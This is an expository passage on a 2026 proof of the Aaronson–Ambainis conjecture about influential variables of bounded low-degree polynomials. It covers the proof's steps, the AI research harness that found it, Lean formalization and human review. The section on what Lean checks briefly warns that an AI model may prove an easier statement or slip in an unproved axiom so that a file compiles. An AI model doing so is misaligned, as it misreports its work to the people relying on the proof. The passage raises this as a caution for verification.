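c · Var^(5/2)/d⁶, with c = √15/(500π⁴) ≈ 0.00008.

This version defines influence with a factor of 1/2 inside the square. With Aaronson and Ambainis's definition, and for a polynomial p with values from 0 to 1, the constant is about 0.0025 and the bound is always at least (Var(p)/d)⁷. Since Var(p) is at most 1/4, Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶ is at least 128 · (Var(p)/d)⁶. Multiplying by the constant gives 0.32 · (Var(p)/d)⁶, which is at least (Var(p)/d)⁷ because Var(p)/d is always less than 0.32. The exponent is 7 instead of 6 only to absorb the constant.

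Most of the proof deals with Boolean-valued functions of any degree. It shows that such a function has an influential variable if it takes each of its two values on enough inputs that have small fractional certificates. The exposition by Blanc and colleagues follows the same plan but uses a simpler argument to get from Boolean-valued functions back to p, which gives a weaker bound of order Var(p)⁸/d¹².

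### Cutting the polynomial at a threshold

For a threshold t, let p_t be the function that equals 1 where p(x) > t and 0 elsewhere. As in the previous section, dividing the weights of a fractional certificate for p at x by |p(x) − t| gives a fractional certificate for p_t at x. This works because, for any input y on the other side of the threshold, the bits where y differs from x have total weight at least |p(x) − p(y)|, which is at least |p(x) − t|.

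If the certificates for p cost at most K, those for p_t therefore cost at most K/|p(x) − t|.

In the four-switch dial, p(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, the weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 form a certificate of total weight 1 at every input. With t = 0.5, p_t equals x₄. The certificate for p_t has total weight 2.5 when p(x) is 0.9, but 10 when p(x) is 0.6 or 0.4.

### The certificate-influence inequality

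Let f be a Boolean-valued function that is not constant. Choose a fractional certificate at every input x, and let K(x) be its cost. Then

max Infᵢ(f) ≥ 4 · E[f(x)/K(x)] · E[(1 − f(x))/K(x)].

The first average is the sum of 1/K(x) over the inputs with value 1, and the second is the sum over the inputs with value 0, each divided by the total number of inputs.

Turturean tests the inequality on the AND of two bits, which is 1 only at 11. At 11, flipping either bit changes the value, so each bit needs weight 1 and the cost is 2. At 01 and 10, only one particular flip changes the value, and the cost is 1. At 00, only flipping both bits does, so weights of 1/2 are enough and the cost is again 1. The right-hand side is therefore

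4 · (1/4 · 1/2) · (3/4 · 1) = 3/8.

The true influence of each bit is 1/2, because flipping it changes the function's value exactly when the other bit is 1. For a function that copies one bit, both sides equal 1, so the constant 4 is the best possible.

For p_t, the reciprocal of the cost is at least |p(x) − t|/K, and the inequality becomes

max Infᵢ(p_t) ≥ 4 · E[(p(x) − t)₊] · E[(t − p(x))₊]/K²,

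where the subscript + replaces negative numbers by 0. Inputs close to the threshold contribute almost nothing to either average. For the dial with t = 0.5, the averages are 0.1 and 0.15, so some bit must have influence at least 0.06 on p_t. Bit 4 in fact has influence 1.

The version with the largest costs, which already follows from the OSSS inequality up to the power of the cost, is too weak here, as the polynomial

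p(x) = x₁/2 + x₂/4 + … + xₙ/2ⁿ

shows. It has degree 1, and its values are the multiples of 1/2ⁿ from 0 up to just below 1. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and so on form a certificate of cost just under 1. Any threshold between two neighbouring values has an input on each side at distance at most 1/2ⁿ, where the certificate for p_t costs at least 2ⁿ − 1. For n = 20, the largest costs therefore guarantee an influence of only about 10⁻¹². The averages guarantee about 1/16 for a threshold near 1/2, because p is far from the threshold on most inputs.

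The version with median costs also follows from the averages. If m₁ and m₀ are the median costs of inputs where f is 1 and 0, respectively, then at least half of the inputs of each kind have at most the median cost. The averages are therefore at least Pr[f = 1]/(2m₁) and Pr[f = 0]/(2m₀), so some variable has influence at least Pr[f = 1] · Pr[f = 0]/(m₀m₁). Blanc and colleagues know of no substantially simpler proof of this weaker version.

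### How much two certificates overlap

The proof of the certificate-influence inequality compares certificates at inputs with different values. From here on, a 1-input is an input with f(x) = 1, and a 0-input is one with f(x) = 0. Write λ_x(i) for the weight of bit i in the certificate at x. The overlap of the certificates at a 1-input x and a 0-input y is the sum of

λ_x(i) · λ_y(i)

over the bits i where x and y differ.

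When f(x) ≠ f(y), ordinary certificates for x and y have an overlap of at least 1. Otherwise the two certificates would share no bit on which x and y differ, so some input would agree with x on x's certificate and with y on y's, and f would have to be both 1 and 0 on that input. Fractional certificates can overlap much less. For the majority of n bits, the inputs 11…1 and 00…0 have fractional certificates with weight 2/n on every bit, and their overlap is only 4/n.

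The overlap is never zero, by a lemma of Raghav Kulkarni and Avishay Tal. Among the bits where x and y differ, let S contain those with λ_x(i) ≤ λ_y(i), and flip the bits of S in x. If this changes the value of f, the bits in S have total weight at least 1 in λ_x. Otherwise the new input still has value 1 and differs from y exactly at the remaining bits, so those have total weight at least 1 in λ_y. In both cases, the smaller of the two weights, summed over the bits where x and y differ, is at least 1, so some bit has positive weight in both certificates.

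The all-pairs inequality states that small overlaps force a large total influence:

Inf₁(f) + … + Infₙ(f) ≥ 4 · E[1/overlap(x, y)],

where x and y are independent random inputs and only pairs with f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0 count towards the average. With ordinary certificates, each term is at most 1, and the inequality follows from the fact that the total influence is at least 4·Var(f), known as the Poincaré inequality. With fractional certificates, 1/overlap can be as large as n/4, as in the majority example, and the Poincaré inequality is no longer enough.

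The total influence can be up to n times the largest one, so this version alone would give a bound that depends on n. The proof therefore assigns a positive number wᵢ to each bit. The weighted overlap is the sum of wᵢ · λ_x(i) · λ_y(i) over the same bits as before, and the weighted all-pairs inequality is

Inf₁(f)/w₁ + … + Infₙ(f)/wₙ ≥ 4 · E[1/overlap_w(x, y)].

### Choosing the weights

The certificate-influence inequality follows from the weighted version by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the square of an average of products by the product of the average squares. Let x now be a random 1-input and y an independent random 0-input. Let M be the largest influence, a = E[1/K(x)] and b = E[1/K(y)]. We must show that 4·Var(f)·ab ≤ M.

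1. Since x and y are independent, ab is the average of 1/(K(x)K(y)). Write this as √overlap_w/(K(x)K(y)) times 1/√overlap_w. By Cauchy–Schwarz, (ab)² is at most E[overlap_w/(K(x)²K(y)²)] · E[1/overlap_w].
2. By the weighted all-pairs inequality, E[1/overlap_w] is at most M/(4·Var(f)) times the sum of all 1/wᵢ.
3. Let uᵢ be the average of λ_x(i)/K(x)², and vᵢ the average of λ_y(i)/K(y)². The first factor in step 1 is at most the sum of wᵢuᵢvᵢ. Because the weights in a certificate add up to its cost, the uᵢ add up to a and the vᵢ to b.
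4. Choose wᵢ = 1/uᵢ. The sum of wᵢuᵢvᵢ is then b, and the sum of 1/wᵢ is a. This gives (ab)² ≤ ab · M/(4·Var(f)), and dividing by ab completes the proof.

(If some uᵢ is 0, we add a small positive number to every uᵢ and let that number tend to 0.) The number of variables n no longer appears, because the weights concentrate the sum on the bits that the certificates use.

### The routing lemma

To prove the all-pairs inequality, Blanc and colleagues use what they call the routing lemma. Call a set T of bits a face of a 1-input x if flipping any subset of T in x leaves the value at 1. For every 1-input x and 0-input y, choose a face T of x that contains only bits where x and y differ. It may be empty. The lemma then provides a 1-input z for each pair (x, y), such that

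- z differs from y only at bits where x and y differ, and at none of the bits in T;
- for each bit i, the probability that random x and y form such a pair and that z and y differ at bit i is at most Infᵢ(f)/4.

One can think of z as the end of a route from y to a 1-input. The route heads towards x but must not use the bits in T, and across all pairs it rarely uses any bit of low influence.

The routing lemma strengthens the Poincaré inequality even when the faces are empty. The Poincaré inequality says that the probability that x is a 1-input and y is a 0-input is at most a quarter of the total influence. The routing lemma gives the same bound when each such pair is weighted by the number of bits that must change to turn y into a 1-input.

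Let τ be the overlap of the certificates at x and y. The all-pairs inequality follows from taking T to be the set of bits i where x and y differ and λ_y(i) > τ.

T is a face of x because its total weight in λ_x is less than 1, and a set of weight less than 1 contains no subset whose flip changes the value of f. The weight is less than 1 because λ_y(i)/τ is greater than 1 for every bit i in T. Multiplying each weight λ_x(i) by λ_y(i)/τ therefore increases the total, unless it is zero, and the new total is at most overlap/τ = 1.

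By the lemma, there is a 1-input z that differs from y only outside T. Since f(z) ≠ f(y), the bits where z and y differ have total weight at least 1 in λ_y. Each has weight at most τ, so there are at least 1/τ of them. The average number of differing bits is therefore at least E[1/overlap], and by the second property it is at most a quarter of the total influence. For the weighted inequality, τ is the weighted overlap, T contains the bits with wᵢ · λ_y(i) > τ, and each differing bit counts as 1/wᵢ.

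### Swapping neighbours

It is enough to prove the routing lemma for opposite inputs, which differ in every bit. Any two inputs x and y are opposite within exactly one subcube, the set of inputs that match x and y on every bit where the two agree. We can therefore apply this case of the lemma in every subcube and average the results.

For opposite inputs, the task is to assign each 1-input x a 1-input z(x) that differs from x at every bit in its face. For every i, z(x) may agree with x at bit i for at most bᵢ of the 1-inputs x, where bᵢ is the number of 1-inputs at which flipping bit i changes the value of f. Half of all inputs at which this flip changes f are 1-inputs, so bᵢ equals 2ⁿ⁻¹ · Infᵢ(f).

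If all faces are empty, a short argument by Blanc and colleagues is enough. They place a token on every 1-input and go through the bits in order. At bit i, they swap the tokens on x and x⁽ⁱ⁾ whenever both are 1-inputs, so each 1-input still has exactly one token after each round. The only tokens that do not flip bit i in its round are those on the bᵢ 1-inputs where the flip would lead to a 0-input. Later rounds do not affect bit i, so exactly bᵢ tokens end with it unchanged.

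For example, the OR of two bits has the 1-inputs 01, 10 and 11. The round for bit 1 swaps the tokens on 01 and 11, and then the round for bit 2 swaps those on 10 and 11. The token from 01 ends on 10, the token from 10 on 11, and the token from 11 on 01. Each bit is kept by exactly one token, and b₁ = b₂ = 1.

With faces, the argument can fail. The set {2} is a face of 11, because 10 is also a 1-input. If we choose this face, the token from 11 has to change bit 2, but it ends on 01, with bit 2 unchanged. Starting with bit 2 would help in this example, but in general the faces vary from input to input. Even if a permutation (a rearrangement of the tokens) satisfies the bounds bᵢ, we can't always make it respect the faces without raising any of the counts. Blanc and colleagues report counterexamples with only three bits.

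### The determinant argument

Turturean considers all permutations of the 1-inputs at once. The proof assigns a variable sᵢ to each bit i and uses a matrix M with one row and one column for each 1-input. The entry in row x and column z is the product of sᵢ over all bits i where x and z agree.

The determinant of a matrix is a sum over all permutations. Each permutation selects one entry from each row and column and contributes their product, with a plus or minus sign. In the determinant of M, the exponent of sᵢ in this product is the number of 1-inputs that keep bit i. Terms from permutations with equal counts and opposite signs therefore cancel.

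For the OR of two bits, the six permutations contribute the following terms.

| 01 goes to | 10 goes to | 11 goes to | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 10 | 11 | + s₁³s₂³ |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | − s₁s₂ |
| 11 | 10 | 01 | − s₁s₂³ |
| 01 | 11 | 10 | − s₁³s₂ |
| 10 | 11 | 01 | + s₁s₂ |
| 11 | 01 | 10 | + s₁s₂ |

One of the positive terms s₁s₂ cancels the negative one, and the sum is

s₁s₂ − s₁³s₂ − s₁s₂³ + s₁³s₂³ = s₁s₂(1 − s₁²)(1 − s₂²).

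A term is minimal if every other term that remains after cancellation has a larger exponent in at least one variable. Here the only minimal term is s₁s₂, and its exponents match b₁ = b₂ = 1.

Choose a face T(x) for every 1-input x. Let M′ be the matrix M with a zero in every entry where x and z agree on some bit of T(x). Only permutations that respect the faces contribute to the determinant of M′. The main step shows that the determinants of M and M′ have the same minimal terms.

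To obtain a row of M′ from rows of M, suppose first that T(x) contains a single bit i. Take row x of M and subtract sᵢ times row x⁽ⁱ⁾. In a column z that agrees with x on bit i, the two parts cancel. In every other column, the result is (1 − sᵢ²) times the entry of row x. So the combination is the row of M′, multiplied by 1 − sᵢ². For a larger face, the same operation for each of its bits gives

(product of 1 − sᵢ² over i in T) · row x of M′ = sum over all subsets S of T of (product of −sᵢ over i in S) · row x^S of M,

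where x^S is x with the bits of S flipped. The identity needs the rows x^S to exist in M, and they do because T is a face, so every x^S is a 1-input.

In matrix form, D·M′ = F·M, where D contains the factors 1 − sᵢ² and F the coefficients on the right. Determinants multiply, so det D · det M′ = det F · det M. Both D and F become the identity matrix when all the variables are 0, so their determinants are polynomials with constant term 1. Multiplying by such a polynomial adds only terms with larger exponents and leaves the minimal terms unchanged, so det M and det M′ have the same minimal terms.

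In the OR example, choose the face {1} for 01 and the face {2} for both 10 and 11. With the columns in the order 01, 10, 11, the row of 11 in M is (s₂, s₁, s₁s₂) and the row of 10 is (1, s₁s₂, s₁). Subtracting s₂ times the row of 10 from the row of 11 gives

(0, s₁(1 − s₂²), 0).

Dividing by 1 − s₂² leaves (0, s₁, 0), so the token from 11 must go to 10. The other faces then force 01 to go to 11 and 10 to go to 01. This is the last permutation in the table, and the determinant of M′ is s₁s₂, the same minimal term as before.

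Two further observations complete the proof. First, det M is not zero, and so has a minimal term, because only the permutation that leaves every 1-input in place keeps every bit everywhere, and nothing can cancel its contribution. Second, in every minimal term of det M, the exponent of sᵢ is at most bᵢ. To prove this for a particular bit i, we choose the face {i} for every x where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is also a 1-input, and the empty face for the other bᵢ 1-inputs. A permutation that respects these faces can keep bit i only at those bᵢ inputs, so the exponent of sᵢ is at most bᵢ in every term of the new determinant. Since the minimal terms do not depend on the faces, the same bound holds for every minimal term of det M, and we can repeat the argument for each bit.

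Some minimal term of det M satisfies all the bounds bᵢ and also occurs in det M′, so at least one permutation must produce it there. That permutation respects the original faces and satisfies the bounds. The argument proves that such a permutation exists without constructing it.

### What is new compared with Reimer's butterfly lemma

Without the bounds bᵢ, the existence of a permutation that respects the faces is equivalent to the butterfly lemma, which David Reimer used to prove his inequality about events that occur disjointly. In the picture that gives the lemma its name, x^T is the body of a butterfly, one wing is the subcube between x and x^T, and the other is the subcube between x^T and the input opposite x. The lemma is difficult because each 1-input x needs a different z. If several could share the same z, we could simply choose z = x^T for every x, since x^T respects every face.

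Turturean's theorem also controls how often each bit stays the same, which is how influence enters the proof. Reimer's proof uses linear algebra too, but it assigns each input a vector over the field of two elements and shows that these vectors are linearly independent. It does not count the bits that a permutation keeps.

Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth had used the butterfly lemma to prove a dual of Reimer's inequality. Let X and Y be two sets of inputs that may have members in common, and for each member of X or Y choose a certificate, which is a set of bits that guarantees membership. For independent random inputs x and y, the probability that x is in X, y is in Y and their certificates have overlap 0 is at most the probability that a single random input is in both sets. For example, let X and Y both contain the two-bit inputs with at least one 1, and let each certificate be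 a single 1. Two such certificates never conflict, so their overlap is always 0 and the first probability is 9/16. The second is 3/4.

Kahn, Saks and Smyth used this inequality to prove a conjecture of Steven Rudich, and Smyth then used it to prove Tardos's conjecture. The 2026 proof reuses two ideas from Kahn, Saks and Smyth's proof: reducing from all pairs to opposite inputs in subcubes, which goes back to Reimer, and using certificates at opposite inputs to find the wings of a butterfly. However, the dual inequality only distinguishes zero overlap from positive overlap, and fractional certificates require a bound that depends on how small a positive overlap is.

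### From the threshold function back to the polynomial

The certificate-influence inequality gives a variable with large influence on p_t, but the conjecture concerns influence on p. Flipping that variable might move p across the threshold while barely changing p, a problem that also arises in Lovett and Zhang's plan. Blanc and colleagues deal with this by averaging over thresholds.

Let μ be the mean of p, and let σ = E|p − μ| be the average distance of p from μ. For every t within σ/4 of μ, both E[(p − t)₊] and E[(t − p)₊] are at least σ/4. Then some variable has influence at least σ²/(4K²) on p_t.

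If flipping a bit moves p across t, either the value above the threshold is within some distance θ of t, or the flip changes p by more than θ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a change larger than θ is at most M/θ², where M is the largest influence on p. For a random t in the allowed interval, which has length σ/2, the probability that p lies between t and t + θ is on average at most 2θ/σ. Together these bounds give

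M/θ² + 4θ/σ ≥ σ²/(4K²).

Setting θ = (σM)^(1/3) makes both terms on the left of order (M/σ²)^(1/3), and solving for M gives M ≥ σ⁸/(8000K⁶). σ is at least Var(p) because p lies between 0 and 1, and K is O(d²), so the largest influence is at least of order Var(p)⁸/d¹², which already proves the conjecture.

### Using every threshold

Turturean obtains better exponents by applying the weighted all-pairs inequality at every threshold and integrating over t. If p(y) < t < p(x), the certificates for p_t are those for p divided by p(x) − t and t − p(y). The reciprocal of their overlap is therefore

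(p(x) − t)(t − p(y))/overlap_w(x, y),

where the overlap now refers to the certificates for p. The integral over all t between p(y) and p(x) is (p(x) − p(y))³/(6 · overlap_w(x, y)).

The influences also simplify. Flipping bit i changes p_t exactly when t lies between the old and new values of p, which is an interval as long as the change in p. The integral of Infᵢ(p_t) over t is therefore the absolute influence Aᵢ = E|p(x) − p(x⁽ⁱ⁾)|. We no longer need to estimate how often p lies just above the threshold, because a flip that barely changes p contributes only a short interval. The result is

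E[(p(x) − p(y))₊³/(6 · overlap_w(x, y))] ≤ ¼ · (A₁/w₁ + … + Aₙ/wₙ).

Applying Cauchy–Schwarz as before, but to pairs on opposite sides of a median m of p, removes the weights and gives E|p − m|³ ≤ 6K² · max Aᵢ. The left-hand side is at least Var(p)^(3/2), so some variable has absolute influence at least Var(p)^(3/2)/(6K²).

Since Infᵢ(p) ≥ Aᵢ², squaring this bound would give an influence of order Var(p)³/d⁸. The last step of the proof avoids the loss from squaring by removing variables whose changes are mostly very small. Let L be the sum of all the Aᵢ, and call a variable weak if

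Infᵢ(p) < 1.6 · (Var(p)/L) · Aᵢ.

The influences of the weak variables add up to less than 1.6 · Var(p). The proof replaces p with its average over all the weak variables, which lowers the variance by at most a quarter of that sum, so at least 60% of the variance remains. The new function no longer depends on the weak variables, its certificates cost no more than before, and no variable's absolute influence rises.

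For example, let p be half of x₁ plus half of the average of 100 other bits. Flipping any one of these 100 bits always changes p by 0.005, so the ratio of its influence to its absolute influence is 0.005. The cutoff 1.6 · Var(p)/L is about 0.1, so all 100 bits are weak. The ratio for x₁ is 0.5, so x₁ is not weak. Averaging p over the weak bits leaves x₁/2 + 1/4, which has 99% of the original variance.

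Applied to the averaged function, the bound on absolute influence gives a variable that is not weak. Its influence on p is therefore at least 1.6 · (Var(p)/L) times its absolute influence, which leads to

max Infᵢ(p) ≥ 0.12 · Var(p)^(5/2)/(L·K²).

For d = 10 and Var(p) = 1/4, the final theorem guarantees a variable with influence at least 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The simpler argument with random thresholds, even with the best known bound on K, guarantees only about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

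### Where low degree enters

The last inequality holds for every non-constant real function of n bits. The proof uses the low degree and boundedness of p only for two estimates, K ≤ (π²/2)d² for the cost of the certificates and L ≤ 2d² for the sum of the absolute influences. Substituting them into the inequality gives the bound 0.0025 · Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶. Turturean proves both estimates from scratch with Markov's inequality and Chebyshev polynomials. Using the better constants already in the literature would make the factor 0.0025 eight times as large.

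For the unbounded polynomial (x₁ + … + xₙ − n/2)/√n + 1/2, each flip changes the value by 1/√n, so every certificate has size at least √n. Both K and L equal √n, and the guaranteed influence is of order 1/n^(3/2), which is consistent with the true influence of 1/n.

### A shorter route through decision trees

Huffstutler and colleagues need only a special case of the certificate-influence inequality. Suppose that a fraction δ₁ of all inputs have value 1 and certificates of cost at most γ₁, and a fraction δ₀ have value 0 and certificates of cost at most γ₀. Then some variable has influence at least δ₀δ₁/(γ₀γ₁). The remaining inputs may have certificates of any cost. Huffstutler and colleagues prove this special case with a compact version of the determinant argument.

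They fix the threshold on p at its mean and first consider only the inputs where p differs from the mean by at least Var(p)/4. At each of these inputs, the answer to whether p is above or below the mean has certificate-like weights with total weight C = O(d²/Var(p)). To extend the answer to the remaining inputs, they measure the weighted distance from each input to the nearest one where the answer is "above", and answer "above" if this distance is below a cutoff between 1/4 and 3/4. For at least one cutoff in this range, the resulting total function has total influence O(C), and its certificates at the original inputs also have total weight O(C).

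A greedy algorithm then repeatedly queries an influential variable of this total function. The resulting decision tree has depth O(d⁶/Var(p)⁵) and gives the right answer on nearly all of those inputs. Its output is therefore correlated with p, and a version of the OSSS inequality then implies that some variable has influence at least of order Var(p)¹²/d¹². Keller and Klein had planned to finish their 2019 proof in the same way.

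## How was the proof found and checked?

AI models produced the statements and arguments of the 2026 proof, and people took responsibility for the paper. David Turturean explains this in a disclosure at the front of the paper. Turturean, who works at PSI, chose the conjecture and developed a research harness, software that runs many copies, or instances, of a language model and organises their work. The harness ran on PSI's infrastructure with instances of an Anthropic model not available to the public. The instances searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them. They also supervised other instances' work and communication.

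Turturean then prompted an instance of a non-public Anthropic model to write a first draft of the paper, edited the draft personally and accepted responsibility for its correctness. AI models also wrote the formal version of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, according to PSI's project notes as summarised in the Chinese news report *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (凤凰网, 2026).

PSI has not named the model. Aaronson calls it "an internal Claude model", and 凤凰网 relays a Business Insider report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not respond to a request for comment. On 9 November, three days after PSI's announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what this model did in pre-release testing,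 including solving two open problems about black holes and formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The list does not include the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and the close dates are not enough to identify PSI's model.

### The run

An appendix to Turturean's paper reconstructs the run but counts days instead of giving calendar dates. Aaronson wrote on 8 November that PSI had told him about the proof several weeks earlier, so the system had probably found it by mid-October.

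Early in the run, various instances brought in Reimer's inequality, his butterfly lemma, and the dual inequality of Kahn, Saks and Smyth from the literature. All three results concern ordinary certificates, and the instances set out to find a version for fractional ones. This choice determined the rest of the proof. Both parts of the idea had already been published, since the dual inequality dates from 2000 and Lovett and Zhang had linked fractional certificates to the conjecture in 2022.

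The appendix then ranks the main statements and methods by when the instances first proposed them and by when they first wrote down a proof. Proofs written down together share a rank, so if two are first, the next is third.

| Statement or method | Order proposed | Order proved |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-influence inequality | 1 | 3 |
| Integration over all thresholds | 2 | 6 |
| Antipodal inequality | 3 | 1 |
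| All-pairs inequality | 4 | 3 |
| Determinant inequality | 5 | 1 |
| Bijection theorem | 6 | 3 |
| Averaging over variables | 7 | 7 |

The antipodal inequality is the counterpart, for opposite inputs, of the all-pairs inequality. The bijection theorem provides the permutation of the 1-inputs that respects every face and rarely leaves a low-influence bit unchanged.

The instances mostly worked backward when proposing statements, starting with the inequality that would yield an influential variable and then looking for statements that would imply it. They proved the statements in roughly the reverse order, starting with the determinant and antipodal inequalities. The bijection theorem comes first in the finished paper but was only the sixth statement proposed. The paper presents the determinant inequality as a corollary of this theorem, although the instances had proved the inequality earlier.

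On the third day, the instances wrote down proofs of the certificate-influence inequality, the all-pairs inequality and the bijection theorem, and the first complete proof of the conjecture. That proof did not use integration over all thresholds, which had been the second proposal and later improved the bound.

Turturean notes that the order of the proofs was judged in hindsight, because it is not always clear when an argument first counted as a proof. The appendix does not give the number of instances or the cost of the run.

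### From exponent 22 to exponent 7

The first complete proof gave a much weaker bound than the published theorem. It showed that a polynomial of variance at least ε has a variable of influence at least (ε/d)²². After Lean had accepted this version, PSI set the system to work on related open problems, using the proof's intermediate results. During this work the instances also sharpened those results, and the exponent fell from 22 to 11 and then to 7, with Lean accepting each version.

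The table gives the three bounds for polynomials with values from 0 to 1. The formula for the second version comes from squaring the bound on absolute influence.

| Version | Largest influence is at least | Exponent | For degree 10 and variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete proof | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ · Var(p)⁸/d¹² | 22 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| With integration over all thresholds | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ · Var(p)³/d⁸ | 11 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
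| With averaging over variables | 0.0025 · Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶ | 7 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The first bound shrinks more slowly with the degree than the exponent 22 suggests. Doubling the degree divides that bound by 2¹², or 4,096, not by 2²². The exponent is so high because it also has to account for the bound's tiny constant. For degree 1 and variance 1/4, the first bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is between (1/4)²² and (1/4)²¹, so no whole number below 22 would work.

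Even the first version settled the conjecture, which asks only for some fixed power. The improvements lowered the bound on the number of classical queries needed to simulate a quantum algorithm. With exponent k, the greedy simulation needs at most on the order of T^(k+1) queries, so the bound fell from T²³ to T¹² and then to T⁸.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small program, checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. It rejects any step that doesn't, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

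The kernel itself could contain a bug, but it is small enough to examine closely, and programmers have written other kernels that also check proofs. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Slides from the Lean project in June 2026 (Lean, 2026) list three alternatives to the standard kernel, two written in Rust and one in Lean itself.

A Lean check would have exposed the error in Keller and Klein's 2019 preprint, because Lean does not accept a proof of one statement as a proof of another, however similar they look.

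But the kernel cannot tell whether a formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, including those of degree, variance and influence. Small slips could make a formal theorem worthless:

- The conjecture requires p to stay between 0 and 1 on all 0/1 inputs. If the formal version required this for all real inputs, only constant polynomials would qualify, and the theorem would be true but empty.
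- The exponent must be the same for all polynomials. If it could depend on the number of variables n, the theorem would follow from the simple fact that some variable has influence at least 4ε/n.

The second danger is smaller here because Turturean's theorem gives the exponent as 7, where the original conjecture has O(1). A reader can compare a formula containing a 7 directly with the paper. O(1) must first be translated into a claim that a constant exists, and the meaning of the whole statement depends on where that claim appears in it.

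AI-written proofs make this inspection more important, since a model that has trouble proving a theorem may prove an easier one instead. A file can also compile when its proof adds an unproved axiom. The blogger gasstationmanager warned in *Updates* (April 2026) that many newcomers to Lean may not know the risks of trusting an AI-written proof merely because it compiles. The post recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the finished proofs against them. People then need to read only the short statements, not the long proofs.

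PSI's formalization covers the main theorem and the corollary that restates it in Aaronson and Ambainis's terms. It therefore includes the original conjecture as well as Turturean's version, as Swayne (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* on the day of the announcement. The consequences for quantum algorithms follow from older arguments by human authors, namely the lemma of Beals and his co-authors and the reduction of Aaronson and Ambainis.

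### Human readers

Several people examined the work before PSI announced it. Jim Halverson, who led the effort at PSI with Turturean, audited the proof and commented on a draft of the paper. Phiala Shanahan commented on the Lean formalization, which has to be examined to find any mismatch between the formal statement and the conjecture.

Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, whom Aaronson had recommended to PSI, gave the proof its most thorough outside reading. They knew the problem well because in August they had proved the simulation conjecture for a fixed number of rounds. In a message that PSI quoted in its announcement, they called the proof "a huge result" and said it brings several lines of earlier work together "in a rather magical way".

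Blanc and colleagues also wrote the exposition dated 10 November. In an opening note, they state that they used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof, that neither Anthropic nor PSI paid them, and that they do not intend to publish the article in a journal or at a conference. They reorganised the proof around four main steps, and their bound has the same powers of the variance and the degree as the bound in the first complete proof from PSI's run.

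Rewriting a proof tests it more thoroughly than reading it does. Aaronson had read all of Keller and Klein's preprint without finding the error. Writing the exposition required its four authors to restate each step, explain why it was needed and relate it to known theorems. The short proof by Huffstutler and his co-authors, also from 10 November, was another check because it rederives part of the central inequality.

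### The announcement and Aaronson's reaction

PSI announced the result on Friday, 6 November 2026, and published the paper and the Lean code on GitHub. Aaronson wrote about it two days later, in a post whose title credits the proof to "AI, of course". He had known about the proof for several weeks but had agreed to keep it secret. His post linked to a copy of the exposition.

Aaronson had not yet understood the proof and wrote that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He said he believed the proof because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

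A month earlier, only the first of these reasons had applied to many other AI-written proofs, and none had applied to some. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate solutions to many optimization problems are hard to compute. The next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that only some of the results had Lean certificates and that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She could not read the paper without help from an AI model, and she complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained appeals to earlier work. A Lean certificate can establish that such a proof is correct, but it does not make the ideas easier to follow.

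Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was not among the 372 results. He regarded it as one of the last problems in quantum query complexity that everyone considered centrally important, and he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. He wondered whether it was really that much harder than the problems OpenAI had solved.

He also did not know how much PSI's harness had contributed compared with the model inside it. Testing this would require giving the same model the problem without the harness, or putting a different model in the harness. The appendix describes only the combination that succeeded.

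Aaronson said he felt a mixture of satisfaction that the conjecture was true, awe, fatigue at the number of old problems being solved, and disappointment that people had not solved this one first. He thought it "very likely that they would have" with some more years. Much of the earlier work supports this view, since Lovett and Zhang's plan had lacked only one inequality. But finding a suitable one was difficult, and Huffstutler and his co-authors had searched for four months without success.

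## What follows from the proof, and what does it leave untouched?

Every result that assumed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture now holds without that assumption. The simulation conjecture is therefore true, so quantum computers save at most a polynomial factor in queries on yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Girish and colleagues proved equivalences that extend this limit to inputs where each bit is 1 with some other fixed probability, or where a fixed share of the bits are 1s.

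### What a random-oracle separation would require

Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that separating BQP from AvgP relative to a random oracle would also prove P ≠ P^#P. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* contains a stronger theorem of this kind, which is now unconditional. It concerns promise problems, where an algorithm has to be right only on inputs that satisfy a given promise. PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP are the versions of BPP and BQP for such problems. The theorem states that if, relative to a random oracle, some problem in PromiseBQP has no efficient randomized classical algorithm that is right on most inputs, then PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP without any oracle.

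Proving such an advantage with a random oracle would therefore also prove that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones when neither has an oracle. This is at least as hard as proving P ≠ P^#P, because classical computers could simulate quantum ones efficiently if P and P^#P were equal.

The main difficulty in the proof is running time, since the simulation conjecture limits only the number of queries. A fast simulation has to find an important variable among perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ positions without examining them one by one. Aaronson and Ambainis looked for a variable of high influence, which requires solving hard counting problems. The newer proof instead uses a position of high query weight. A quantum computer can estimate query weight by running the algorithm on a random input, stopping just before a randomly chosen query and measuring which position the algorithm is about to query.

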